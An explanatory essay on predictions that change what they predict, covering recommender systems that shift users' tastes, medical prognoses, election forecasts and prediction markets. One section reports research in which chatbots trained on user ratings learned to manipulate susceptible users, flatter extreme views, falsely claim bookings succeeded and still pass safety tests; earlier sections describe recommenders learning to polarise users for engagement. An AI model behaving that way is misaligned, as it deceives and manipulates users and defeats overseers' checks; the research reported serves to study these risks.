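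Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor "consequence-blind" if it ignores the influence of its predictions when it judges how likely they are to come true. This is the most important property for safety. A predictor with no model of itself might have it, but may later develop such a model. In *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes argued that a system that looks for patterns everywhere would eventually form hypotheses about its own situation, even if training never rewarded this.

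Byrnes also described how a predictor that knows the effects of its forecasts could, through a simple mistake, choose forecasts based on those effects. Suppose it expects a bank to fail and also expects a quiet week in the markets, then realises that announcing the failure would cause a panic. It should stop expecting a quiet week. If it becomes less confident about the failure instead, its forecast now depends on the effects of announcing it. Commenters replied that gradient training wouldn't reward such behaviour, and Byrnes agreed that it would be a side effect. He later added a note to *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, which had replaced his original proposal, saying he was no longer excited about this direction.

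### The price of ignorance

A predictor without a model of itself can't deliberately steer events through its predictions. For example, the village shop's website scored best by announcing 85% instead of the honest 70%, but a predictor that doesn't know it supplies the website's figure can't reason its way to this exaggeration. If it trusts the website's record, it will give the honest figure. It can still reach a harmful fixed point, such as a 90% chance of a bank run. Developers can also select, from many predictors that lack a model of themselves, one whose errors happen to make events more predictable.

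The cost in accuracy depends on how strongly people respond. Suppose a predictor knows how the public reacts to a published forecast, but has no idea what the forecast will be and guesses 50%. It calculates what would follow and gives that as its answer, which then becomes the published forecast:

| Event | Its answer | What then happens | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village appeal succeeds | 64% | 68.2% | 4.2 |
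| Bank run | 47.6% | 44.6% | 3.0 |
| Candidate's share of the vote | 60% | 45% | 15 |

A forecaster that knew its answer would be published could avoid all three errors by calculating a fixed point. The ignorant predictor could also avoid them if it learned that the published forecasts are usually right, but it would then be searching for self-fulfilling answers again. One commenter on Byrnes's proposal argued that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Ignorance of this doesn't make forecasts less accurate when they have no effect on the outcome, as with comets. Designs that have a system predict what would happen without its prediction are meant to remove that effect for other questions too.

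## Recommendation systems that change what people want

A recommender system predicts which posts, videos or products each user will engage with, and puts the most promising ones at the top of a feed. Users never see the predictions, but the resulting order influences them. In an experiment described in *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people looked at screenshots of a Reddit feed in which the researchers had moved posts up or down. A post's odds of engagement were about 40% lower in sixth to tenth place than at the top. Participants rarely said that a post's position had influenced them, and it didn't change their opinion of the post.

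A prediction that a post will be popular helps to make it popular. Months of seeing recommended posts may also change what users like. The platform then trains its next model on clicks that its earlier models helped to shape.

### Three ways to raise the click rate

Suppose a news site shows each of its 1,000 readers one article a day, about either sport or politics. Half the readers are keen and click on 40% of the articles about their favourite of the two subjects, while the casual half click on 20%. Everyone clicks on 10% of the articles about the other subject.

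| What the site does | Click rate | Clicks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Picks subjects at random | 20% | 200 |
| Learns each reader's favourite subject | 30% | 300 |
| Learns, then makes the casual readers keen | 40% | 400 |
| Learns, then drives the casual readers away | 40% | 200 |

A manager who looked only at the click rate couldn't tell whether the casual readers had become keen or had left. Counting total clicks would reveal the lost readers, but it would still reward the site for changing people's tastes. In the simulated news site described earlier, the audience and its interests both drifted.

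*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies the distinction between learning and steering to whole platforms. A platform can steer its users directly or through the people who make the content. For example, if a video platform rewards creators for making similar videos every week, their audiences become easier to predict.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders

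A short-sighted recommender ranks articles by how likely a person is to click on them immediately. Only a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on long-run engagement is rewarded for making people easier to please later. Companies including Meta and YouTube have worked on such recommenders because they can increase engagement.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating users' opinions to get more engagement later. They call tampering "learnable" if changing users' opinions is possible and would increase the reward. A recommender "exploits" tampering if at least one of its recommendations differs from what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect opinions.

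Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two. Each right-wing article makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised.

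Suppose each right-wing article raises the chance of a click on left-wing articles by a tenth of its current value. Showing one right-wing article at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on each of the 29 left-wing articles that follow, or 1.16 expected clicks in total. The best plan is to show seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, which gives about 18 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles. A recommender that maximized only the next click would never follow the better plan, even with accurate estimates of this user's tastes, because a left-wing article is more likely to get a click at every step.

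Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning algorithm on five types of user, and it learned to change some users' tastes. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing articles, and the second half showing mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it couldn't change, it showed them what they liked. The algorithm used the same strategy with four types of user that weren't in its training.

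Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a cruder method, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck to the source with the best record. They find it worrying that their algorithm kept learning to tamper even though this method, which didn't aim to tamper, earned a similar number of clicks. But the result suggests that a platform in this position would lose little by ruling out deliberate tampering. The simulation is evidence that a standard algorithm can find and use a way to polarise people if one exists, but not that real users respond as these did, because the researchers wrote that response into the rules.

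Companies can reintroduce steering when they choose between short-sighted models. In an A/B test, a platform tries different models on randomly chosen groups of users, and Hardt and colleagues count this as a method that accounts for a model's effects on people. A test that lasts several weeks can favour steering in the same way as the railway's trial of ten models at ten stations.

### Measuring how far tastes move

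Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating, before a recommender is released, how it would change people's tastes. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network infers each user's tastes and how those tastes change, so developers can use it to simulate how the same users would respond to a new recommender.

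The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose real tastes they could check. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes there.

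Each recommender received three scores. The first, engagement, measured how well the chosen items matched users' tastes at the time. The second measured how well the same items matched the tastes users had at the start, and the third how well they matched the tastes users would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
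| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender trained for long-run engagement got 31% more of it than the short-sighted one. But it changed users' tastes so much that the items they ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender changed tastes in the same direction, but less, so a recommender can change tastes without being rewarded for it.

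The penalised recommenders were also rewarded for recommending items that suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% for the long-run recommender, which few companies would accept willingly. The penalised short-sighted recommender gained engagement, but they call its behaviour "somewhat arbitrary" because it optimised the penalised goal only one step at a time.

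A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so it would have to rely on the network's estimates. These ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-run recommender inside the simulation, the network estimated its total across the three scores at 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the experiment so that recommenders would benefit from manipulation. Their results support the method as a way to compare recommenders, but don't show how much real recommenders change people.

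### What would people have liked otherwise?

To measure how much a recommender changed someone's tastes, we need to know how those tastes would have developed without it. Suppose a user spends 20% of their time on political posts when they join a platform and 45% a year later, and that the share would have reached 30% with a random feed or 35% with a chronological one. The recommender added 25, 15 or 10 percentage points, depending on whether we compare the result with the user's starting share, the random feed or the chronological feed.

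None of these baselines is neutral. If a platform treats every change from a user's original tastes as harm, it has a reason to keep people as they are. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics independently. A recommender rewarded according to a model of this person's old interests would keep showing them very little about politics.

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's effects with how tastes would develop if people could see and consider everything available. Nobody can collect data on such people, so they use a random feed as a substitute. But a random feed influences people too, and its effects depend on what creators have chosen to publish. In the simulation, tastes drifted even with the random feed, in the opposite direction from the drift with the trained recommenders.

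Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change in taste. They list some changes they consider fairly safe and flag recommenders whose effects are very different from these. This is reasonable as a warning system, but it will also flag a music service that introduces its listeners to jazz, so someone still has to decide whether the listeners are better off.

### Experiments on real feeds

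*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a platform's own algorithm can change political views. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility towards the other party changed significantly.

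Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. After people switched to the algorithmic feed, it led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those people returned to the chronological feed. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also have differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

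This asymmetry may explain why large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. It also makes the chronological feed a poor baseline for anyone who has already used the algorithm, because the algorithm has influenced which accounts they follow.

Other researchers have tested rankings of their own design. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants received either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between participants'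 feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

The effect is small, though the researchers note that the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The gap was one of ten main outcomes they tested, and most of the others, including well-being and knowledge of the news, didn't change. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), an earlier experiment on X, found a similar change of about two points after altering how many hostile political posts people saw, which makes the result more credible. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so changing people's phone feeds as well might have a larger effect.

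These experiments show that ranking can change people's opinions, but they don't test whether a recommender has learned to change them. In two of the experiments, researchers designed the rankings. In the third, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts chosen by X's algorithm had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A system optimized only for immediate engagement would also choose such posts, and it might shift opinions by accident if engaging posts happen to be more conservative.

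Simple ranking rules can have strong effects without any planning. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the combination of personalising popularity-based rankings and rewarding engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

To find out whether a recommender has learned to change users' tastes, researchers could train a copy in a simulation where tastes never change and compare its choices with the original's. People without access to the training system could look for recommendations that get few clicks but make later ones more successful, such as the right-wing articles that a simulated recommender showed to left-wing users. This evidence would rarely be conclusive, because a recommender that is still finding out what a new user likes will also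 show some unpopular items.

### Performative power

How much a platform could gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power. To measure it, we choose a group of people, a type of behaviour and a set of changes the platform could make. Let *z*(*u*) be the present behaviour of person *u*, and *z*′(*u*) their behaviour after a given change. The platform's power is the largest value, over all the changes, of

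the average over all people of |*z*(*u*) − *z*′(*u*)|.

If a new ranking makes half the users watch three more minutes of political video a day and the other half three fewer, total viewing stays the same. The platform's power over this viewing is still at least three minutes a day, because increases and decreases don't cancel in this measure.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a platform's power limits how much it can gain by steering. If *P* is the platform's power and *L* is the most its loss can change per unit of change in behaviour, then ordinary training on past data gives a loss at most 4*LP* higher than the best the platform could achieve by steering. A platform with little power therefore has little to gain from steering. One with a lot of power may have much to gain, but the theorem doesn't show that it will steer.

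In simplified models, a platform has the most power over users when it can personalise its decisions completely, and competition reduces that power. Two firms with identical services may have none, because users lose nothing by leaving. If many small firms share the same users, each has little reason to steer them, and together the firms approach the kind of stable point that repeated retraining reaches. If the firms colluded, they would have the power of a monopoly.

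*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this power for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and they made about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the researchers combined a one-place drop with adverts or shopping boxes above the results, the top result lost 66% of its clicks.

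The experiment was modelled on a real dispute. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in its search results and displaying its own service prominently. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to turn measurements from such an experiment into an estimate of economic power. Suppose Google supplies 80% of a shopping site's visits from search, and 70% of those come when the site is among the top two results. If a demotion removed 42% of these top-two visits, the site would lose about 24% of all its visits from search.

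Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured only small rearrangements, so Google's power over clicks may be greater than they found. But power over clicks is different from power over tastes, since someone who clicks on another shop because it appears first hasn't necessarily changed their mind.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot trained on users' ratings has much the same incentives as a recommender. It can get better ratings by giving better answers or by influencing the people who give the ratings. Users are easier to influence than paid raters because they reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, while the chatbot usually has no information about an individual paid rater.

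*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations about temptations such as taking drugs, the chatbot came to target susceptible users, as described earlier, even when only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in.

The task most like recommendation involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then gave the chatbot better ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, so more users went ahead. Its first message changed users in a way that made them easier to please. The researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

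Attempts to prevent the behaviour sometimes only changed its form. A chatbot whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users that their tickets were booked. When another model removed the problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It also improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

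The chatbots trained on user ratings learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. Yet even on two standard tests for flattery, they often scored no worse than before the training. A developer who relied on those tests could conclude that the training had done no harm.

These results depend on simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour. The paper cites a separate study in which training on feedback from real people led models to mislead the people judging their answers, so the basic incentive is not just a product of the simulation. There is less evidence that chatbots learn to change users over a long period. Extending the conversations to as many as ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, but the training was too unstable for this to be reassuring.

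### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to reward a recommender only for the next click. This removes the direct incentive to change people for later gain, but the recommender can no longer plan for things users value, such as a language course that is dull at first and rewarding after a month. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender without long-run planning got about a quarter less engagement and still changed people's tastes. Developers would also have to avoid choosing between models by their long-run results. Rotating models between users, which worked in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, is less suitable for audiences with different tastes.

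Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest, but do not test, a compromise for platforms that want some long-run planning. Separate models would represent the interests of users, creators and society, and only the model representing users would be short-sighted. But a far-sighted model representing creators might also learn to change what users want.

Most remedies for "reward tampering", in which an AI system interferes with its own reward function, don't work on a recommender that changes what its users want. A recommender that polarises people changes the users and leaves its reward function intact, so it still gets one point per click. Several of the proposed remedies require the system's observations to contain no information about users' hidden tastes. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it needs to see past clicks to learn anything useful, and those clicks carry information about users'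 tastes.

A penalty on changes in taste targets the problem more directly and allows some planning. But it requires a baseline, a good model of how users change, and a company willing to give up engagement. If the model is wrong about a group of users, the recommender may learn to change their tastes without being penalized.

Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, although users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. The chatbot experiments are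 a reason for caution, because a rating is also a stated preference, and a system trained to raise ratings can learn to influence them.

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people reported slightly more negative experiences with feeds ranked to reduce hostility. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These small losses suggest that commercial pressure doesn't rule out such changes, at least for the rankings tested.

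A platform can monitor how its users change no matter what it rewards, but random checks may miss harm to a small group. If a chatbot behaves badly with 2% of its users, a random check of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of those affected, and will usually include only one or two. Platforms would do better to look separately at people who seem especially easy to influence.

To measure gradual changes in taste, a platform could give some new users a simple feed from the day they join and compare them with everyone else. The findings on X suggest that starting early matters, since switching the algorithm off later may not undo its effects. The platform could lose revenue, because people with the simple feed might use it less. The comparison would also be imperfect, because their friends and favourite creators would still be reacting to the algorithm.

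## Forecasts that people act on: medicine, elections and markets

Unlike users of a recommender system, doctors, voters and traders see the forecasts, and often ask for them when deciding what to do. The outcome then depends partly on their decisions, so a forecast can look accurate because people acted on it.

### A prognosis that nobody can check

Some patients survive a cardiac arrest but remain in a coma. Doctors estimate their chances of recovery from reflexes, brain recordings and blood tests, and may withdraw life support if the outlook is poor. If they do, the patient dies, as predicted. In *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mayli Mertens calls the prediction "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have recovered and "operative" if the patient would have died anyway. As with the hospital model described earlier, the prediction looks correct in the records in both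 cases.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists to review the cases of 1,431 patients who had died at one hospital and judge what would have happened if treatment had continued. Most of the patients had died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor recovery. In 64% of the cases, at least one specialist thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive. In 16%, every specialist who reviewed the case thought so.

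A 1% chance is a low threshold, and the reviewers all put the chance at 10% or more in only 18 cases. They also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. The study is good evidence that doctors sometimes withdraw treatment when recovery is still possible, but it can't show how many of these patients would have recovered.

Patients whose treatment continues provide better evidence. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome. Of these 33, 29 had been tested in the first week, and five of those tested had lacked reflexes in their pupils and corneas, a standard sign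 of a poor outlook. By the last test in the first two weeks, only one of the 33 still lacked these reflexes, and none had two or more bad signs.

These results support the existing guidelines, which tell doctors to wait and to combine several tests. But the group was small. Even if all 33 patients had been given every test, a test with a real false-alarm rate of almost 9% would produce no false alarms one time in 20. The researchers also left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early. Those patients' signs were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, so probably few of them would have recovered. But that inference relies on the signs the study was testing, and Goetze and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a self-fulfilling bias.

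### A model that ranks patients better and harms them

Statistical models can produce the same problem on a larger scale. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who, according to a model, will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

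To see what happens to the model's record, suppose the hospital has 50 patients with each kind of tumour and used to treat them all.

| Tumour | Alive after six months if treated | Alive after six months if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 30% |

Of the 100 patients, 55 live for six months under the old policy and 45 under the new one. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This chance rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the new policy widens the gap between the two groups. Anyone who monitored only this measure would conclude that the model was working better.

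A calibration check would find an error, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. Many experts recommend updating a model when its performance changes. Here, the updated model would correctly predict 30% survival for these patients and 60% for the others, but the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would help. The updated model is performatively stable, like the newspaper forecast that settled at a 90% chance of a bank run.

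Van Amsterdam and colleagues also consider two groups of patients whom doctors previously either all treated or all left untreated. They prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has changed nobody's chances. Either the doctors make the same choices as before, or the treatment has no effect on the patients for whom they choose differently.

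A useful model may become less accurate when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 20% risk of a heart attack and half have a 5% risk, and a new model leads doctors to give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. The measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk falls from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A regulator who looked only at that number might withdraw a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

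The proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with two groups and a uniform policy beforehand. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models with better rankings even when the treatment's effects were ordinary in size. They did not estimate how many models in use are harmful in this way, but their examples show that a hospital can't judge a model's benefit from its accuracy alone.

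### Forecasts for a stated treatment

An ordinary medical model estimates what will happen on the assumption that, in the words of *From algorithms to action*, "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". If doctors use the model to change those decisions, that assumption no longer holds and the estimates may be wrong.

*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Researchers hoped it would identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. It rated people with asthma as low risk, probably because hospitals had been giving them intensive care, which they would not have received at home.

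Adding the treatment to the model as one more predictor doesn't solve this. A heart-disease model from New Zealand gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medicine a five-year risk of 15%. If a doctor changes the entry to "no medicine", the predicted risk falls to 11%. This happens because people who take the medicine tend to have had worse health to begin with, and the model doesn't record all of those differences, not because the medicine causes heart disease.

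Van Geloven and colleagues want models to estimate the risk under each treatment the doctor is considering, an approach known as prediction under interventions. In the cancer example, the model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 30% without it, and patients with slow-growing tumours 60% either way. The hospital could then see which patients radiotherapy would help. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, such models also prevent the loop in which doctors' reactions distort later forecasts. This is plausible because a forecast for untreated patients stays correct when doctors start treating more people, as long as the model accounts for who gets treated.

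Suitable data are hard to get. A hospital that has always treated everyone has no records of what happens without treatment. Randomised trials supply this information, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Researchers who instead use ordinary records have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. To test whether a finished model helps, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

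Some psychiatrists think this criticism of ordinary models goes too far. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that models that don't estimate causes are not necessarily useless or harmful, because they are meant only to predict outcomes. They are right about uses such as telling a family what to expect under the usual care, but their defence is much weaker when a doctor uses the forecast to decide who gets the treatment.

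### Do election odds keep voters at home?

A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning. Newspapers used to report mainly the vote share, but many now publish the chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people react to each number in a survey of 4,151 Americans. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected a share of 56.5% on average, while those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%.

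To find out whether this affects voting, the researchers ran a game with 1,171 people. In each of five rounds, a player belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a forecast with randomly chosen odds and vote shares. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the odds were 20 points from even, and by 6.9 when they were 40 points from even. The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, but the shares were never more than 10 points from even, so the game was less likely to reveal one.

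Lower turnout changes the result only if it affects the two sides differently. Suppose 52% of citizens support one candidate and 48% the other, and 60% of each group normally votes. If a forecast giving the favourite a 90% chance of winning lowers turnout by 6.9 points among the favourite's supporters only, the favourite gets 48.9% of the vote and loses. If turnout falls equally on both sides, the favourite still gets 52%. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the leading team reacted more strongly than the trailing one. They instead based their suggestion that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 on evidence that Democrats saw more of these forecasts and were unusually confident of winning.

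Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the survey showed too little confidence rather than too much. People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance put it at only 70%. This doesn't refute the study, because the same people expected a landslide, which is a reason not to vote.

Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments, raised a better objection. His own studies found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, and the bias in their beliefs was smallest in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. One of the study's authors replied that saying one will vote takes no effort. In their survey, 93% said they would, which left little room to detect a difference. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed the exchange in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and concluded that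 he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed too. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does. Telephone calls telling people that a race was close raised turnout among those who answered. Postcards had no detectable effect, including in the experiment that Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues ran during the 2010 elections for US state governors (*One in a Million*, 2017). In a survey experiment before the 2022 French presidential election, real forecasts changed people's expectations, in a direction that depended on how the forecast was presented. There is therefore good evidence that forecasts change expectations, but nobody has shown that published odds changed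 turnout in a real election as much as they did in the game.

### Prices that traders can push

Forecasts also move markets. On the night of the 2018 US elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because of an error in how it processed partial vote counts. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields jumped temporarily.

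In a prediction market, the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as a forecast. Suppose such a price replaces the newspaper's figure in the bank-run example, and depositors react to it the same way. Small traders can't noticeably move the price, so they compare it with the chance of a run that results from it. They sell at 30 cents, where the chance is lower than the price, and buy at 80 cents, where it is higher. Trading therefore moves the price to one of the two stable fixed points, 10 or 90 cents, as monthly retraining did.

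A large trader might also profit by causing the event they bet on. Someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each gains $8,000 if the event happens, and may be able to make it happen for less than that. In the bank run, they might only have to move the price. If the price is 57 cents and falling, buying enough contracts to push it up to 62 takes it past the tipping point at 60. Other traders then have a reason to keep buying until it reaches 90 cents, so even a brief manipulation could decide whether the bank survives.

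Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested whether the effects of manipulation last, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users could donate their winnings to charity. In each market they placed a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, placed one that lowered it by five, or did nothing. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Many economists had thought that traders would quickly undo any manipulation. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders or if another site published odds on the same question. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave similar results.

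The random bets carried no information, so the experiment is strong evidence that a false price can last. It didn't test whether a false price changes the event itself. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their price changes may have lasted because they were small enough to look believable, so a manipulator might find it much harder to make a large change last.

A famous investor can move prices without trying to deceive anyone. If the investor buys a company's shares, others copy the purchase and the price rises, which seems to confirm the choice. A warning can have the opposite effect and make itself look mistaken. Suppose investment funds have money for four projects that will return 14%, 10%, 6% and 2%, an average of 8%. The investor announces that such funds are a poor choice, and people withdraw half the money. The funds keep their two best projects, so their average return rises to 12%.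 This pattern would be hard to confirm in real returns because many other things affect them.

### Talking down the better option

A forecaster can also affect events by influencing which option someone chooses. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits the economist Robin Hanson with the term "decision markets", for markets that forecast the results of possible decisions. It credits Othman and Sandholm with the first formal study of a person who bases a decision on experts' forecasts.

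Suppose a company will launch one of two products. Product A has a 60% chance of success and product B has 10%, but only the forecaster knows this. The company launches whichever product gets the higher forecast, then pays the forecaster according to the quadratic score used earlier.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Product launched | Expected score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
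| 60% | 10% | A | 0.52 | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | B | 0.82 | 10% |

The forecaster earns more by understating A's chances, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. A forecaster maximising its score for a single event also gains from predictability, but it has to make the event it announces more likely. Here the forecaster can't change either product's chances, but it gains by changing which one the company chooses. The company never learns that the forecast for A was false, because it never launches A. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward dishonesty under any scoring rule.

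Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose at random now and then. Suppose the company launches the product with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability it gave to launching that product. A score on the product with the worse forecast is therefore multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely the company launches it. The forecaster's expected payment is now the sum of its expected scores on both products, whichever one it recommends. An honest forecaster can expect 0.52 + 0.82 = 1.34. Falsely forecasting 5% for A reduces the expected score on A to −0.085 and the total to 0.735.

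The drawback is that the company sometimes launches a product it expects to fail, which lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 57.5% in this example. The company can reduce this loss by choosing the worse product, B, less often, but then the payments become more extreme. If B has a 5% chance of being chosen, an honest forecaster gets 19.6 if the company launches B and it fails, and owes 12.4 if it succeeds. At 1%, these amounts are 98 and 62. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies these large swings, and the large losses that the decision-maker may face, as a serious drawback. The forecaster also has to believe that the company will launch the worse product when the lottery selects it. Unlike a company launching a snack, a surgeon can't make such a promise about an operation.

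### Do conditional markets measure causes?

Decision markets usually use conditional bets, which the organiser cancels and refunds unless a certain decision is made. One market might forecast how many patients survive if surgeons operate, and another how many survive if they don't. In 2025, people argued online over whether the prices in these markets can guide decisions at all.

Critics argued that the prices measure association, not cause. If surgeons operate only on patients strong enough for surgery, traders should expect good survival after operations even if operating does nothing. Mistaking that association for an effect of surgery is the same error that made blood-pressure medicine look dangerous. The problem arises whenever the people who decide know something the traders don't.

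A company could avoid that problem by promising to do whatever the market recommends, but the critics said the prices would still be misleading. Suppose product A has a 60% chance of success. A trader thinks product C is equally likely to be a sure success or a sure failure, and expects other traders to find out which before the market closes. If C is a failure, its price will collapse, the company will launch A instead, and the trader will get a refund. The bet will stand only if C is a success, so the trader will pay almost $1 for a contract on C despite thinking it has only a 50% chance of success.

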